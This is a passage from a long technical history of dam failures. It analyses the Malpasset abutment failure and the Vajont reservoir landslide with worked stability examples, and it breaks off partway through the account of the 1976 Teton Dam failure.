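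The largest blocks of concrete from the bottom of the left side still had gneiss stuck to their undersides, so the break had happened in the rock below the dam, and the joint between rock and concrete had held. A survey of the remains showed that the whole arch had rotated about its right-hand end, moving up to 60 cm, and a gap had opened between the dam and the rock upstream. The thrust block had slid about two metres.

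Investigators ruled out an earthquake, blasting for the motorway and bad concrete. Engineers from Électricité de France (EDF), the state power company, then pressed jacks against the walls of a test tunnel to measure how stiff the gneiss was. They repeated the test at seven other dam sites. Malpasset's rock was the least stiff, at around 1,000 MPa, a tenth of the figure at many of the others.

### How the abutment failed

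Jean Bellier, Coyne's partner, and Marcel Mary, one of the court's experts, published in 1967 and 1968 the account that most specialists now accept:

1. As the reservoir rises, the arch pushes harder into the left abutment and compresses the gneiss. Because of the direction of the foliation, the push travels deep into the rock instead of spreading out.
2. Compression closes the small cracks in the gneiss, so this zone becomes much less permeable. It acts as an underground extension of the dam.
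3. Water seeping in from the reservoir can't get through the compressed zone, and its pressure builds up behind it.
4. The soft rock gives way a little and the dam moves downstream. A crack opens along its upstream edge and follows the foliation downwards, and the reservoir fills it.
5. A wedge of rock is now loose between the crack and the fault. The water pushes it up the slope of the fault, and the bottom of the dam loses its support.
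6. The arch transfers its load to the thrust block, which slides. With one end no longer held, the arch breaks up.

The second step was new to engineers. Pierre Habib, who worked at the École Polytechnique's solid mechanics laboratory, suspected that the thrust of the dam might change the permeability of this gneiss. Jean Bernaix reported the laboratory's tests in his 1967 thesis. The rock let so little water through that leaks along the sides of a core could spoil an ordinary test, in which water flows from one end to the other. The laboratory therefore drilled a hole partway down the middle of each core. Water forced outwards from the hole tended to open the cracks, and water forced inwards from outside squeezed them shut.

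The researchers compared the permeability at a slight opening pressure of 1 bar with that at a squeezing pressure of 50 bars. It did not change in some compact limestones. In the other rocks from outside Malpasset, it fell by a factor of less than 10 or 20, but in some Malpasset samples it fell by a factor of more than 100. The range of pressures was realistic, since 50 bars (5 MPa) is about the stress Coyne allowed in the arch.

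The rock's strength had shown no such sign of danger. It averaged 36.5 MPa, about as strong as concrete, but the results varied widely and larger samples were weaker, which indicated cracks of every size. Nobody could test the wedge itself, because the flood had carried it away.

Suppose water seeps along a 50 m path from the reservoir to the open air, and the dam compresses the rock along the last 5 m. The water loses pressure along each stretch in proportion to the resistance there.

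| Permeability of the last 5 m | Share of reservoir pressure left where that stretch begins |
|---|---|
| same as the rest | 10% |
| 10 times lower | 53% |
| 100 times lower | 92% |

In the last case the leakage also drops by about 90%, so an engineer who looked only for leaks would have thought the foundation was improving.

### Londe's wedge test, and why drains help

Coyne died a few months after the failure, and Pierre Londe, an engineer at his firm, took over the work on foundations. Londe developed a way to test whether a large block of rock under a dam could move. As Duffaut and Larouzée describe it, three planes of weakness cut a block out of the abutment, and five forces act on it: its weight, the dam's thrust, and the water pressure on each of the three planes.

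The engineer adds up the forces to find which way they push the block. If they pull it away from all three planes, it lifts out. If they hold it against one plane, it can slide on that plane, and if they hold it against two, it can slide along the line where they meet. The engineer then compares the push in that direction with the available friction. The water pressures are the least certain forces, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several values for each.

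A simplified version in two dimensions shows the effect of drains. Take a strip of abutment one metre wide. A vertical crack 30 m deep forms its upstream face, and a fault rises from the bottom of the crack to the surface at 45 degrees. The reservoir stands 30 m above the top of the crack, and the friction coefficient on the fault is 0.6. The forces are:

- weight of the rock and of the concrete standing on it: 14,600 kN
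- horizontal thrust from the dam: 25,000 kN
- water in the crack, also pushing horizontally: 13,200 kN
- uplift on the fault, if the pressure falls steadily to zero at the surface: 12,500 kN

The weight and the two horizontal forces together press the block onto the fault with 0.707 × (14,600 + 38,200), or about 37,300 kN. They push it up the fault with 0.707 × (38,200 − 14,600), or about 16,700 kN. So:

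factor of safety = 0.6 × (37,300 − uplift) / 16,700

| Case | Factor of safety |
|---|---|
| Uplift ignored | 1.34 |
| Uplift included | 0.89 |
| Uplift included, stronger concrete | 0.89 |
| Uplift included, arch half as thick again | 0.99 |
| Drains halve the uplift | 1.12 |
| No drains, and compressed rock holds full pressure along the lower half of the fault | 0.67 |

Stronger concrete makes no difference, because the reservoir pushes just as hard on a strong arch as on a weak one and the arch passes the push on to the rock. A thicker arch helps a little through its weight. Drains do more than half as much concrete again, at far lower cost. (The dimensions are invented, but the slope of the fault is close to the real one.)

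Drains might not have been enough at Malpasset, where the rock was also unusually soft. The UWE case history cites both Londe and Karl Terzaghi for the view that, in hindsight, giving up the arch design would have been wise.

### What remains disputed

Not everyone accepts the second step. Shaffner, a US Army Corps of Engineers geologist, mentions the idea that the dam's load reduced the rock's permeability in the notes to a set of training slides, *Turning Geologic Data into Knowledge*, but adds, without naming anyone, that others later discounted it. French specialists still include it, and so does UWE. Duffaut and Larouzée acknowledge that opinions differ on whether the sensitivity of the rock's permeability or its softness mattered more. The remedy is the same either way, because in the example above the block already slides under ordinary uplift, and the compressed zone only makes it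 slide sooner.

The court cases were about whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. The agriculture minister appointed six engineers to find the cause, and the court at Draguignan appointed six experts to establish who was responsible. The court's experts blamed the Génie Rural. They argued that engineers had known about uplift since the Bouzey dam failed in 1895, and that nobody had tested the rock or controlled the first filling. The two groups could not agree, so in 1962 the court appointed six more experts. This last group agreed that water under the left bank had caused the failure but thought the mechanism had been unknown when Coyne designed the dam. In 1964 all 18 met, and 14 called the failure unforeseeable. The courts acquitted everyone, and the last ruling came in 1971.

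Both sides had a point, because engineers knew about uplift but had not applied that knowledge to the rock foundations of arch dams. Coyne had strengthened gravity dams against uplift in the 1930s. But Bernard Goguel (2022), in *Malpasset presentation to ICOLD visitors*, says Coyne did not consider it in arch dams or deep in their foundations, and that leaving out drains and pressure gauges was normal practice. Engineers reasoned that uplift on an arch dam is small because its base is narrow. That is true of the base, but they left out the much larger surfaces inside the rock.

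It is also unclear how much the geologists knew. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development says they had seen a fault by 1946, while Duffaut and Larouzée write that nobody suspected the main fault before the flood exposed it. These may well be different faults, because the 1946 study came before the dam's site changed. Shaffner harshly criticizes Corroy's five reports, which had no maps, cross-sections or boring records. He suggests that the geologists may not have known about the switch to an arch, but Corroy's 1950 letter makes that unlikely in Corroy's case.

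Duffaut and Larouzée think the technical inquiries missed the deeper causes. They draw on the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only when the holes line up. They list 21 human failures and class 16 of them as "induced", meaning that the people involved could have acted otherwise. They also emphasise Coyne's reputation. Corroy told the trial that Coyne, who he said had the soul of a geologist, had "subjugated" him. He had left decisions about further exploration to Coyne. When a local newspaper printed warnings about the dam in 1957, the mayor of Fréjus replied that Coyne had built more than eighty others.

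The count of 21 failures is not worth much. Duffaut and Larouzée call each one necessary for the disaster, but they include the guard's lack of a telephone, and a telephone could not have saved the dam. They are more convincing on particular decisions. Corroy approved a different kind of dam on a new site by post, and a department with no dam engineers received measurements it couldn't interpret. According to UWE, Londe thought instruments in the rock and the arch would probably have given at least several months' warning. If he was right, an organisation with someone who could interpret the readings could have prevented the deaths even without understanding the mechanism.

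Many people who have written about Malpasset had ties to it. Duffaut's father sat on the minister's commission. Goguel spent his career at Coyne's firm, and his father Jean was the commission's geologist. They had unusually good access to the evidence but may also have been inclined to judge Coyne leniently.

### What changed

French engineers began to treat the abutment as part of the structure. Londe and his colleague Francis Sabarly recommended a line of drains in the foundations of arch dams, close behind the grout curtain, and moved the curtain well upstream. Drains there can remove the water before it builds up against the compressed rock. Designers also started to look for wedges of rock that could move. EDF measured rock stiffness at all its later dam sites and never again found values as low as those at Malpasset. The inverted pendulum, which detects very small movements of a dam's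 foundation, had appeared in 1958 and gradually came into general use.

The state changed its rules more slowly. In the 1950s a commission of qualified engineers reviewed hydroelectric dams, but Malpasset was exempt because it was an irrigation dam. St. Francis had similarly been exempt from California's review because a city was building it. A decree of 13 June 1966 set up a permanent technical committee to examine every dam over 20 m high, whichever ministry was in charge. Three ministries named two members each and jointly chose two independent experts, one of them a geologist. The government tightened the rules in 1970 and rewrote them in 2007.

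Larouzée and Duffaut call Malpasset an accelerator of rock mechanics, which fits the dates, since work in the field began before the failure. EDF had employed a specialist, Joseph Talobre, since 1946, and he published a textbook called *La Mécanique des Roches* in 1957. An EDF director told the 1964 trial that rock mechanics was a science in its infancy, but he exaggerated when he added that he was tempted to say Malpasset had given birth to it. Within about ten years of the failure, Londe and Habib had launched four doctoral projects on cracked rock, including Bernaix's and one by Claude Louis on how water flows through cracks. Louis worked at Karlsruhe under Leopold Müller, who had also investigated the Monte Toc slide at Vajont.

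Malpasset had more influence on the work of the International Society for Rock Mechanics, founded in Salzburg in 1962, than on its founding. None of the French accounts claims that the failure led to the society's creation, and the subject already had specialists and a textbook. Londe and Sabarly presented their findings on stress and permeability under arch dams at the society's first congress, in Lisbon. (Larouzée and Duffaut date this to 1964, but Goguel and the published proceedings give 1966.) In 1973 the society and ICOLD jointly sponsored Londe's guide to rock mechanics and dam foundations, which made his wedge analysis widely available.

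Shaffner says that some dam builders took at least 15 years to understand this kind of failure and design for it, and that others were still building arch dams in the 1960s and 1970s without checking for loose blocks. His example is the US Bureau of Reclamation, which he says learned the lesson only after finishing one of the dams he shows. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 15 years, and he notes that geologists and engineers at the Bureau's Auburn site in California were looking for such blocks in the early 1970s, slightly sooner than that figure implies. Still, the delay left work for later engineers. Fifty years after one dam was built, geologists mapping its downstream abutment found a block that could move.

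## The Vajont disaster of 1963 and reservoir landslides

The engineers at Vajont took much more care over their abutments than those at Malpasset. In July 1958, more than a year before Malpasset failed, the experts inspecting the works agreed to pin the valley sides below the dam with rock anchors. The abutments and the dam both held in 1963. *The 1963 Vaiont Landslide* (Genevois and Ghirotti, 2005) cites an estimate that the dam withstood eight times its design load. The disaster happened because a mountainside just upstream slid into the reservoir and drove the water over the top of the dam.

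The Società Adriatica di Elettricità (SADE), which supplied north-east Italy with electricity, built the dam in the gorge of the Vajont river, opposite the town of Longarone in the Piave valley. It is about 262 m high and only 22 m thick at the base, and it was then the tallest arch dam in the world. SADE planned to fill the reservoir to 722.5 m, 3 m below the crest. (All reservoir levels in this section are heights above sea level.)

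At 10:39 p.m. on 9 October 1963, about 270 million cubic metres of rock, more than the volume of the full reservoir, broke away from Monte Toc on the left bank. The mass was 2 km long and up to 250 m thick. In less than 45 seconds it moved 300 to 400 m, at up to 30 metres per second, ran up against the far side of the valley and stopped. Some 25 to 30 million cubic metres of water went over the dam in a wave more than 100 m above the crest, then fell into the Piave valley and destroyed Longarone and several villages. About 2,000 people died. The dam lost only the road along its crest and part of a parapet.

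### The warnings

SADE's geologist, Giorgio Dal Piaz, had been reporting on the valley since 1928. *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013) finds that until the spring of 1959 the dam's planners worried mainly about the rock at the abutments. The only reservoir slope they studied closely was the one under the village of Erto, on the right bank. The rock mechanics specialist Leopold Müller noted in August 1957 that the rock on the left bank was poor, but Dal Piaz did not report on that side in detail until July 1960, when the reservoir was already filling.

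On 22 March 1959 a landslide fell into another new reservoir, at Pontesei, a few kilometres away. Genevois and Tecca give its volume as 3 million cubic metres, Genevois and Ghirotti as 6 million. The slide raised a wave about 20 m high, which overtopped the dam and killed one person. So six months before the Vajont dam was complete, its builders knew that a slide could send water over a sound dam.

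Carlo Semenza, who had designed the Vajont dam, took this seriously. He asked Müller to plan a study of the reservoir's slopes, and Müller gave the geological mapping to two young geologists, Franco Giudici and Edoardo Semenza, who was Carlo's son. By June 1960 they had concluded that an enormous ancient landslide lay on the left bank, and Edoardo Semenza thought the reservoir could set it moving again. They had several kinds of evidence:

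- A band of crushed rock ran for about 1.5 km along the left side of the gorge, with springs and sinkholes along it. They took it for the surface on which the old slide had moved.
- A hill on the right bank, the Colle Isolato, looked like a piece of the left bank that the river had since cut off. When the water was low in 1961, they could see old river gravel underneath it.
- The beds of rock on Monte Toc sloped steeply towards the valley and then seemed to flatten out near the gorge, like the back and seat of a chair.
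- A fault separated the eastern edge of the suspected slide from solid rock.

Most of the senior experts did not accept this, partly because the beds at the front of the supposed slide looked undisturbed. Dal Piaz expected only small, slow movements. Pietro Caloi, a geophysicist, measured how fast shock waves travelled through the slope and reported in February 1960 that it was sound rock under 10 to 12 m of debris. Three boreholes drilled that summer showed no sliding surface at the expected depth.

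The slope began to move in March 1960, when the water reached about 590 m. In October, with the reservoir near 650 m, part of it was moving by more than 3 cm a day, and an M-shaped crack about 2 km long opened across the mountain. On 4 November about 700,000 cubic metres of the slope fell into the reservoir. Caloi repeated his survey in December and found the rock only a tenth as stiff as before, with firmer material only at depths of 100 to 150 m or more. He thought the rock had been breaking up during the year, though his first survey may have been wrong.

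Müller reported in February 1961 that about 200 million cubic metres were moving and that nobody could stop them. His estimate was close to the 270 million that eventually fell. But he believed the mass consisted of separate parts that would come down at different times, and he hoped SADE could control them. Francesco Penta, a geologist on the board that inspected the dam for the state, still thought in October 1961 that the slide was shallow and possibly dormant. Because the experts disagreed so much, SADE could find support for almost any course.

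Carlo Semenza was less confident than his advisers. In April 1961 he wrote that "things are probably bigger than us". He died that October. His successor, Alberico Biadene, had worked on the project from the start, but the discussions with Müller and the younger Semenza ended.

### The model and the 700 m limit

SADE took two main precautions. It dug a bypass tunnel through the right bank, so that if a slide cut the reservoir in two, engineers could still control the water trapped upstream. It also asked Augusto Ghetti, a professor of hydraulics at Padua, to find out how big a wave a slide would make.

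Ghetti used a 1:200 model of the valley, 29 m long and 12 m wide. His team used rounded gravel to represent the rock and dragged it into the water at various speeds, sometimes in one piece and sometimes in two. With the reservoir full, slides lasting 1.5 to 3 minutes sent waves of 11.5 to 22 m over the dam. With the water at 700 m, even the worst case sent only about 20,000 cubic metres of water over the crest. Ghetti therefore reported in July 1962 that 700 m was a safe level.

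The real slide came when the reservoir was at about 700 m, and it sent over a thousand times as much water across the dam. An inquiry by ENEL, the state power company that had taken over from SADE, later found the model's hydraulics reliable. It attributed the difference to the slide's size and speed, which the engineers had to guess. Speed matters a great deal because a slide that covers the same distance in half the time has about four times the energy. The model's gravel may also have been a poor substitute for the rock. Water can escape through loose gravel, but the real slide moved almost as a single block and pushed nearly all the water out of its way.

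The 700 m limit was a reasonable conclusion from the tests, but it held only for slides like those in the model. The engineers mistakenly assumed it would hold for any slide into the reservoir.

### Raising and lowering the reservoir

SADE's plan was to let the slope creep, meaning move slowly and steadily, and to keep the creep slow by adjusting the water level. Surveyors measured markers on the mountain, and if these moved too fast, the operators lowered the reservoir. They went through three cycles:

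| Filling | Highest level | Creep near that level | After lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 1960 | about 650 m | 3 to 4 cm a day | under 1 mm a day at 600 m |
| October 1961 to late 1962 | about 700 m | 1.2 to 1.5 cm a day | stopped at about 650 m |
| April to September 1963 | 710 m | 1 cm a day in early September | rose to 20 cm a day at about 700 m |

Müller had suggested that the rock moved when water first soaked it and would be steadier when the water returned to that level. The second filling seemed to confirm this, because the slope moved far less than in 1960 as the water passed 650 m. In the third filling, the slope again moved little below 700 m. If Müller was right, SADE could bring the reservoir up to its full level by wetting the slope one strip at a time.

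This was close to what the American engineer Ralph Peck later called the observational method, but the operators knew only the reservoir level and not the water pressure on the sliding surface, which they also needed to measure. SADE had put four pipes into the mountain in 1961 to measure groundwater, and one failed at once. According to Genevois and Tecca, none of the pipes reached the sliding surface. They were also perforated along their length, so they measured only an average of the pressures they passed through. One initially recorded a pressure equivalent to a water level 90 m above the reservoir's, and nobody seems to have found out why.

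Rain also made the effect of lowering the reservoir harder to judge. Dykes and Bromhead (2018), in *New, simplified and improved interpretation of the Vaiont landslide mechanics*, argue that movement followed rainfall closely whatever the reservoir level. The operators lowered the water after wet periods, when the slope was already draining, so they may have attributed some of the slowing caused by drier weather to the lower water level. They could not separate the two effects from only two successful cycles.

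Cracked rock and clay also do not regain their strength when the water goes down, so the slope was more damaged at each filling than at the one before. By the end of the first cycle, the mass had already moved about a metre on average. The operators saw slower creep in 1962, but they could not tell from it how much strength the slope had left.

In March 1963 SADE asked for permission to fill the reservoir to 715 m. In July the mayor of Erto complained of cloudy water, rumbling and tremors. The water reached 710 m on 4 September, and the slope's creep rose from 0.5 to 1 cm a day. Starting around 27 September, the operators lowered the reservoir by about 10 m in 12 days, but this time the slope kept accelerating.

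Müller had warned in 1961 that lowering the water could cause fast movement. A reservoir pushes on the foot of a slope and helps hold it up. When the water drops, that support goes immediately, while water inside the slope may take longer to drain. The limestone at Vajont drained quickly, so this effect may have been small. But the operators had few good options by then, because they could not empty the reservoir quickly and lowering it faster might have made matters worse.

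On 8 October the authorities moved to clear the lower slopes of Monte Toc up to 730 m, which was 30 m above the water and consistent with the waves in Ghetti's tests. Nobody evacuated Longarone. A telephone operator who had overheard the engineers' calls asked whether the town was in danger, and they said it was not. On the morning of the 9th the engineer in charge of the site wrote that he wanted to lower the reservoir to 695 m to leave a margin for waves.

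### Could the measurements have given the date?

Barry Voight, an American geologist, pointed out in 1988 that the markers' speeds were inversely proportional to the time left before the slide. A slope moving at 2 cm a day with 20 days left, for example, would be moving at 4 cm a day with 10 days left and at 20 cm a day with two. One divided by the speed therefore falls in a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives the date of failure. Voight thought someone using this method could have predicted the Vajont slide more than 10 days ahead.

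Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues gave the pattern a physical basis in *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*. They modeled the slope as a block on an incline and used a friction law from earthquake research, in which friction depends on how fast the surfaces slide and how long they have been in contact. The block keeps accelerating if friction falls as its speed rises. If friction rises with speed, the block may accelerate for a while but then settles at a steady speed.

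They fitted this model to four markers at Vajont and found that most of the results pointed to a runaway slide. But versions in which the slope stabilized fitted the data almost as well. They also studied La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps that accelerated to 9 cm a day in 1987 and then slowed down without collapsing. An engineer watching Vajont in late September 1963, when it was moving more slowly than that, could not have known for certain whether the slope would collapse or stabilize.

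A forecast of the slide's date would still have been useful, since evacuating a town unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving people in the path of a wave. But the date alone would not have given anyone a reason to evacuate Longarone, because the engineers, who did expect a slide, thought the wave would be small.

### Forces on the slope

The rock of Monte Toc is mostly limestone, with thin beds of clay between some of the layers. Specialists now generally agree that the slide moved along these clay beds, which are about 5 to 15 cm thick. In 1964, however, Müller wrote that there was no clay on the sliding surface, and a 1967 study agreed. Hendron and Patton later went back to the site and found clay layers that continued over large areas, which they reported in *Vaiont Slide, A Geotechnical Analysis Based on New Geologic Observations* (1985).

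A block on an inclined plane shows why the clay matters. Friction and water pressure work as in the Malpasset example, but here the block's own weight drives it downhill. For a plane at an angle β:

factor of safety = (weight × cos β − water force) × tan φ / (weight × sin β)

Here φ is the friction angle, the angle of the steepest slope on which a dry block can rest without sliding. Its tangent is the friction coefficient from the earlier examples.

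For example, a slab of rock 100 m thick, resting on a plane that slopes at 20 degrees, weighs 2,300 kN per square metre measured horizontally. This weight has a component of about 790 kN that pulls the slab downhill and one of 2,160 kN that presses it against the plane. Water pressure on the plane equivalent to a depth of 30 m would reduce the pressing force by about 310 kN.

| Friction angle | Factor of safety, dry | Factor of safety, with water |
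|---|---|---|
| 25° | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 12° | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Laboratory tests on the clay at Vajont gave friction angles between 5 and 16 degrees, with an average of about 12. But when Hendron and Patton used a two-dimensional cross-section to calculate the friction angle needed to hold the slope up, they got 17 to 28 degrees. By that calculation, a slope resting on clay with a friction angle of 12 degrees would have slid even without a reservoir. Since the slope had stood for thousands of years, either something besides the clay was holding it or the calculation was wrong.

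Hendron and Patton attributed the missing resistance to solid rock along the slide's eastern edge, which they included by analyzing the slide in three dimensions. They also thought water pressure came from two sources. The reservoir soaked the broken rock above the clay, while rain falling higher up the mountain fed the limestone below, where the water pushed up on the clay. If so, heavy rain and a high reservoir together would make the slope less stable than either would alone.

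Other calculations had given a required friction angle of only about 12 degrees or less, which fits the clay without any resistance from the sides. The answers differ because each investigator had to assume the shape of the buried surface and the water pressure on it. A calculation of this kind can show only that a set of assumptions is possible.

### Why the slide moved so fast

A slope that has only just lost its balance should accelerate slowly. If the slab in the example were in balance and then lost 3 per cent of its resistance, it would accelerate at about 0.1 metres per second squared and be moving at 8 metres per second after 300 m, even if nothing else slowed it down. If it lost half its resistance, it would reach 25 metres per second in 15 seconds. Something like the second case must have happened at Vajont, and most of the argument since has been about how the slope lost so much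 resistance.

Friction heats the clay beneath a moving slide. In the example, with a friction angle of 12 degrees, each metre of sliding could warm a centimetre-thick layer of wet clay by about 15°C. Water expands more than clay when it warms, so if it can't escape, its pressure rises and the friction drops. The slide then moves faster and makes more heat. Hendron and Patton's report included a calculation of this kind. Ioannis Vardoulakis later calculated that heating could bring the slide to 20 metres per second in eight seconds, after 74 metres. But other researchers found that heating could not have had much effect until the slide had been moving for some time, so it doesn't explain how the slide started.

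The clay itself may have weakened as the slope moved faster. Theodora Tika and John Hutchinson tested two samples from the sliding surface in a machine that turns one ring of clay against another. At slow speeds, the friction angle was about 10 degrees. At more than 100 mm a minute, it rose briefly and then fell to as low as 4.4 degrees. Later tests at over a metre per second gave similarly low values, and friction in wet clay dropped enough to explain the slide without pressure from heating. This theory is simpler than the heating theory and rests on measurements of the actual clay. Like the heating theory, though, it doesn't explain how the slope first sped up from 20 cm a day to 100 mm a minute, which is more than 700 times faster.

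**Cracking.** Christopher Kilburn and David Petley concentrated on that earlier stage. Clay buried under more than 100 m of rock can be brittle. Small cracks grow and join up, slowly at first and then faster, even if the load stays the same, and water speeds this up by attacking the clay at the crack tips. When the cracks link into one continuous surface, the resistance to sliding drops suddenly. This accounts for the weeks of acceleration, the abrupt collapse and Voight's straight line.

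These explanations are compatible. Cracking could have released the slide, and faster sliding or heat could then have weakened the clay further. But cracking could have played this role only if the clay was still largely intact in 1960, rather than already sheared from end to end by an ancient landslide.

### Was there an ancient landslide?

After the disaster, Edoardo Semenza seemed to have been right, and most specialists came to accept the ancient landslide he had proposed. Dykes and Bromhead reject it. *The Vaiont landslide*, their companion paper on the evidence, goes through his observations one at a time. The crushed rock he found lay next to a fault, which could have crushed it, and nobody found the same band closer to the dam. The Colle Isolato could have come from a much smaller slide off the wall of the gorge. Glaciers could have shaped the hollows and terraces on the mountain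 that looked like the marks of an old slide.

Dykes and Bromhead argue mainly from the shape of the sliding surface, which was supposed to resemble a chair with a flat seat near the gorge. A three-dimensional map published in 2013 by a team led by Andrea Bistacchi shows this seat sloping by up to 20 degrees. A flat seat would have held back the rock above it, so the slope could have stood on very weak clay. Without one, clay that had already sheared could not have held the mountain up. Dykes and Bromhead conclude that the slide was new in 1963, and that it broke loose when the last unbroken limestone beds at the north-eastern edge gave way. The clay then lost about half its strength, which was enough on its own to explain the slide's speed.

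They also attribute less of the failure to the reservoir. Using a friction angle of 25 degrees, they calculate that filling it to 700 m lowered the slope's factor of safety by only 3 per cent, from 1.03 to just under 1. They think rain did more to prepare the slope for failure, and that the slope would have failed eventually without a dam. But the slope was so close to failure that even this small reduction mattered, and without the reservoir there would have been no wave.

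Their account explains the slide's speed without any special mechanism, but it depends heavily on one map of a mostly buried surface and on water pressures that nobody measured. Genevois and Tecca, writing before these papers, note that deep trenches on the mountain seemed to support Semenza, and many specialists still treat the slide as an old one. Both sides agree that there was weak clay under the slope, and both need strong rock at its eastern edge to explain why it stayed in place until 1963.

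The dispute affects how geologists should search for dangerous slopes. If Semenza was right, they can find many of them by looking for old landslides. If Dykes and Bromhead are right, a slope that has never moved can be just as dangerous, so geologists also need to look for weak layers that tilt towards the water.

### What changed

Before Vajont, dam designers did not usually check whether the slopes around a reservoir were stable. In 1985, Hendron and Patton wrote that engineers and geologists were now generally obliged to do so. Genevois and Tecca call the disaster a turning point, and say that engineers who assess such slopes always compare them with Vajont, at least implicitly. Since the new checks address exactly what failed at Vajont, there is little reason to doubt that the disaster led to them.

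Geologists now map the whole rim of a reservoir to look for old slides and weak beds. If they find a slope that may be unstable, engineers can drill into it and measure movement underground as well as on the surface. They also need to measure the water pressure on the sliding surface, which SADE's pipes did not do adequately.

Engineers also have better ways to estimate waves. In 2011, Steven Ward and Simon Day simulated the Vajont slide and reproduced a splash about 200 m up the opposite slope and more than 30 million cubic metres of water going over the dam. They already knew how large and fast the slide had been, but for a slope that has not yet failed, engineers still have to guess the speed, as Ghetti did. It is therefore sensible to simulate some speeds that seem too high.

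In its 2002 guidance on reservoir landslides, ICOLD told dam owners to search for signs of past movement, study weak layers that slope towards the reservoir, and act promptly on instrument readings. It warned about the combined effect of rain and rapid changes in water level, which is why operators at many reservoirs limit how fast they lower the water. It also said that planners must allow for the worst case, because it is hard to predict when a slide will happen, how fast it will move and what wave it will cause. The planners at Vajont had also considered a worst case, but they based it on a model that did not include the kind of slide that occurred.

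Large old landslides lined the Cromwell Gorge in New Zealand, which the Clyde Dam's reservoir was going to flood. Engineers recognised how serious the problem was only after construction had begun. They delayed filling the reservoir while crews drove kilometres of drainage tunnels into the slopes and piled rock and gravel against the foot of some slopes. Engineers then raised the reservoir in stages in 1992 and 1993, pausing to read the instruments, and no large slide followed. The work added greatly to the cost of the project and would have cost less if it had been planned from the start.

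The Three Gorges reservoir in China was too big for the same treatment. It stretches some 600 km along the Yangtze, with thousands of known landslides on its banks. The operators first raised the water to 135 m in June 2003. On 14 July, after weeks of rain, about 24 million cubic metres of rock slid into a tributary at Qianjiangping. The slide and its wave killed 24 people, some of them in fishing boats. It was less than a tenth the size of the Vajont slide and far from the dam, but it came within weeks of the first filling. Engineers can stabilise only the worst slopes. For the rest, they have to rely on monitoring, moving people away, and recognising in time which moving slopes are about to fail.

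## The Teton failure of 1976 and seepage through earth dams

The crest of Teton Dam, in Idaho, collapsed about five hours after people first saw muddy water, whereas the slope above the Vajont reservoir had moved for more than three years before it fell. The US Bureau of Reclamation had been building dams for 74 years without losing one, and its contractor had brought Teton to full height only in November 1975.

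The US interior secretary and the governor of Idaho appointed an Independent Panel of nine experts. One of them was Ralph Peck, whose observational method was similar to SADE's plan for Vajont. Within six months, the Panel's report, *Failure of Teton Dam* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976), concluded that the builders had largely followed the design, but that the design did not suit the site.

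### The site and the design

The Bureau wanted the dam for irrigation, flood control and power. It rose 93 m above the river bed and was about 945 m long, and its reservoir could hold 355 million cubic metres of water. The canyon walls are welded tuff, a hard rock made of volcanic ash. Most of the rock's steep cracks are less than 13 mm wide, but many are several centimetres wide and a few are wide enough for a person to enter. Water could move through the rock almost as easily in one direction as in another.

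The Bureau built the core of the dam from windblown silt found on the plains beside the canyon. The silt had very little clay to bind it, so moving water could easily pick it up. A soil's plasticity index is the range of water content, in percentage points, over which it can be moulded like clay. *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a study of how the engineers made their decisions, gives the silt's average index as 3. Forty per cent of the samples had no plasticity.

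In 1969 crews tested how well they could grout the rock. The top 21 m took so much grout that sealing it would have cost too much. The designers decided instead to cut through this layer with a key trench about 21 m deep on the upper part of each abutment. Crews filled the trench with the same silt as the core. It was only 9 m wide at the bottom, and its walls rose 2 m for every metre they spread outwards and were almost vertical in places. Below the trench floor the designers relied on a grout curtain, which crews injected through a concrete strip about 0.9 m wide, called a grout cap.

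The Bureau had never used a deep key trench before. The design won an award for saving money, which the awarding body later withdrew.

The designers put no filter between the silt and the cracked rock. They placed a zone of sand and gravel downstream of the core to act as a drain, but it contained too much fine material to drain well and did not extend into the trench. If water got past the silt and the grout, the dam had no reliable way to let it out without soil washing away too.

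### Why nobody could slow the filling

The Bureau began to fill the reservoir on 3 October 1975. Its rules limited the rise to 0.3 m a day once the water was within about 40 m of the crest. To stay within that limit during the spring snowmelt, it would need the main outlet, which could release 96 cubic metres per second. The auxiliary outlet could release only 24. The contractor was supposed to finish the main outlet by the end of March 1976 but was still coating its steel lining in June.

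In March the engineer in charge of the site, Robert Robison, asked for permission to fill the reservoir faster. The snow was deep that winter, and he wanted the reservoir nearly full to test the turbines and see how well the grout worked. The Bureau's office in Denver doubled the limit to 0.6 m a day. From 11 May the water rose by an average of 0.9 m a day, and by 1.3 m on the fastest day.

Robison warned the Denver office on 14 May that opening the main outlet early would interrupt the painting and lead the contractor to claim compensation for the delay. The office replied on 4 June that he need not use the outlet unless the filling caused problems. The letter was still in the post when the dam failed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also looked into the delay. Its report *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977) suggests that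 the Bureau had let the filling exceed its limit to avoid such claims.

The Bureau's head of design told Congress that in 36 other cases it had relaxed its limits on how fast a new reservoir could fill, without trouble, and that in eight of them the water had risen faster than at Teton. But those dams stood on different foundations, so their record was not evidence that filling Teton quickly was safe.

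Chadwick and colleagues calculated that if the Bureau had kept to a filling rate of 0.3 m a day, the water would have been about 18 m lower on 5 June. They concluded that slower filling would only have postponed the failure, but they also accepted that slow filling, together with pressure gauges downstream of the trench, might have given engineers time to lower the water and investigate. Both statements can be true if slow filling would have helped only with such gauges, and the Bureau had installed none. It had 19 observation wells around the site, but only one on the right abutment downstream of the dam. Water levels in the right-bank wells rose quickly in the last weeks, but the staff sent the readings to Denver by the usual route, and they arrived the day after the failure.

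### 5 June 1976

On 3 June, staff noticed small springs in the canyon wall 400 m or more downstream of the dam. The water was clear, which Robison took as a sign that the groundwater was behaving normally. An inspector looked over the dam until about 9 p.m. on 4 June and saw nothing wrong, and nobody was on duty overnight.

At about 7 a.m. on Saturday, 5 June, workers arriving at the site saw a damp patch where the dam met the right abutment, about 40 m below the crest. Muddy water was also coming out near the foot of the dam. By 8:30 a.m. an engineer, Jan Ringel, had estimated the lower leak at 0.6 to 0.8 cubic metres per second. When Robison arrived at 9, it had grown to more than one cubic metre per second. He thought the water was coming out of the rock rather than through the dam, and that his crews could control it. He considered warning people downstream but did not want to cause a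 panic.

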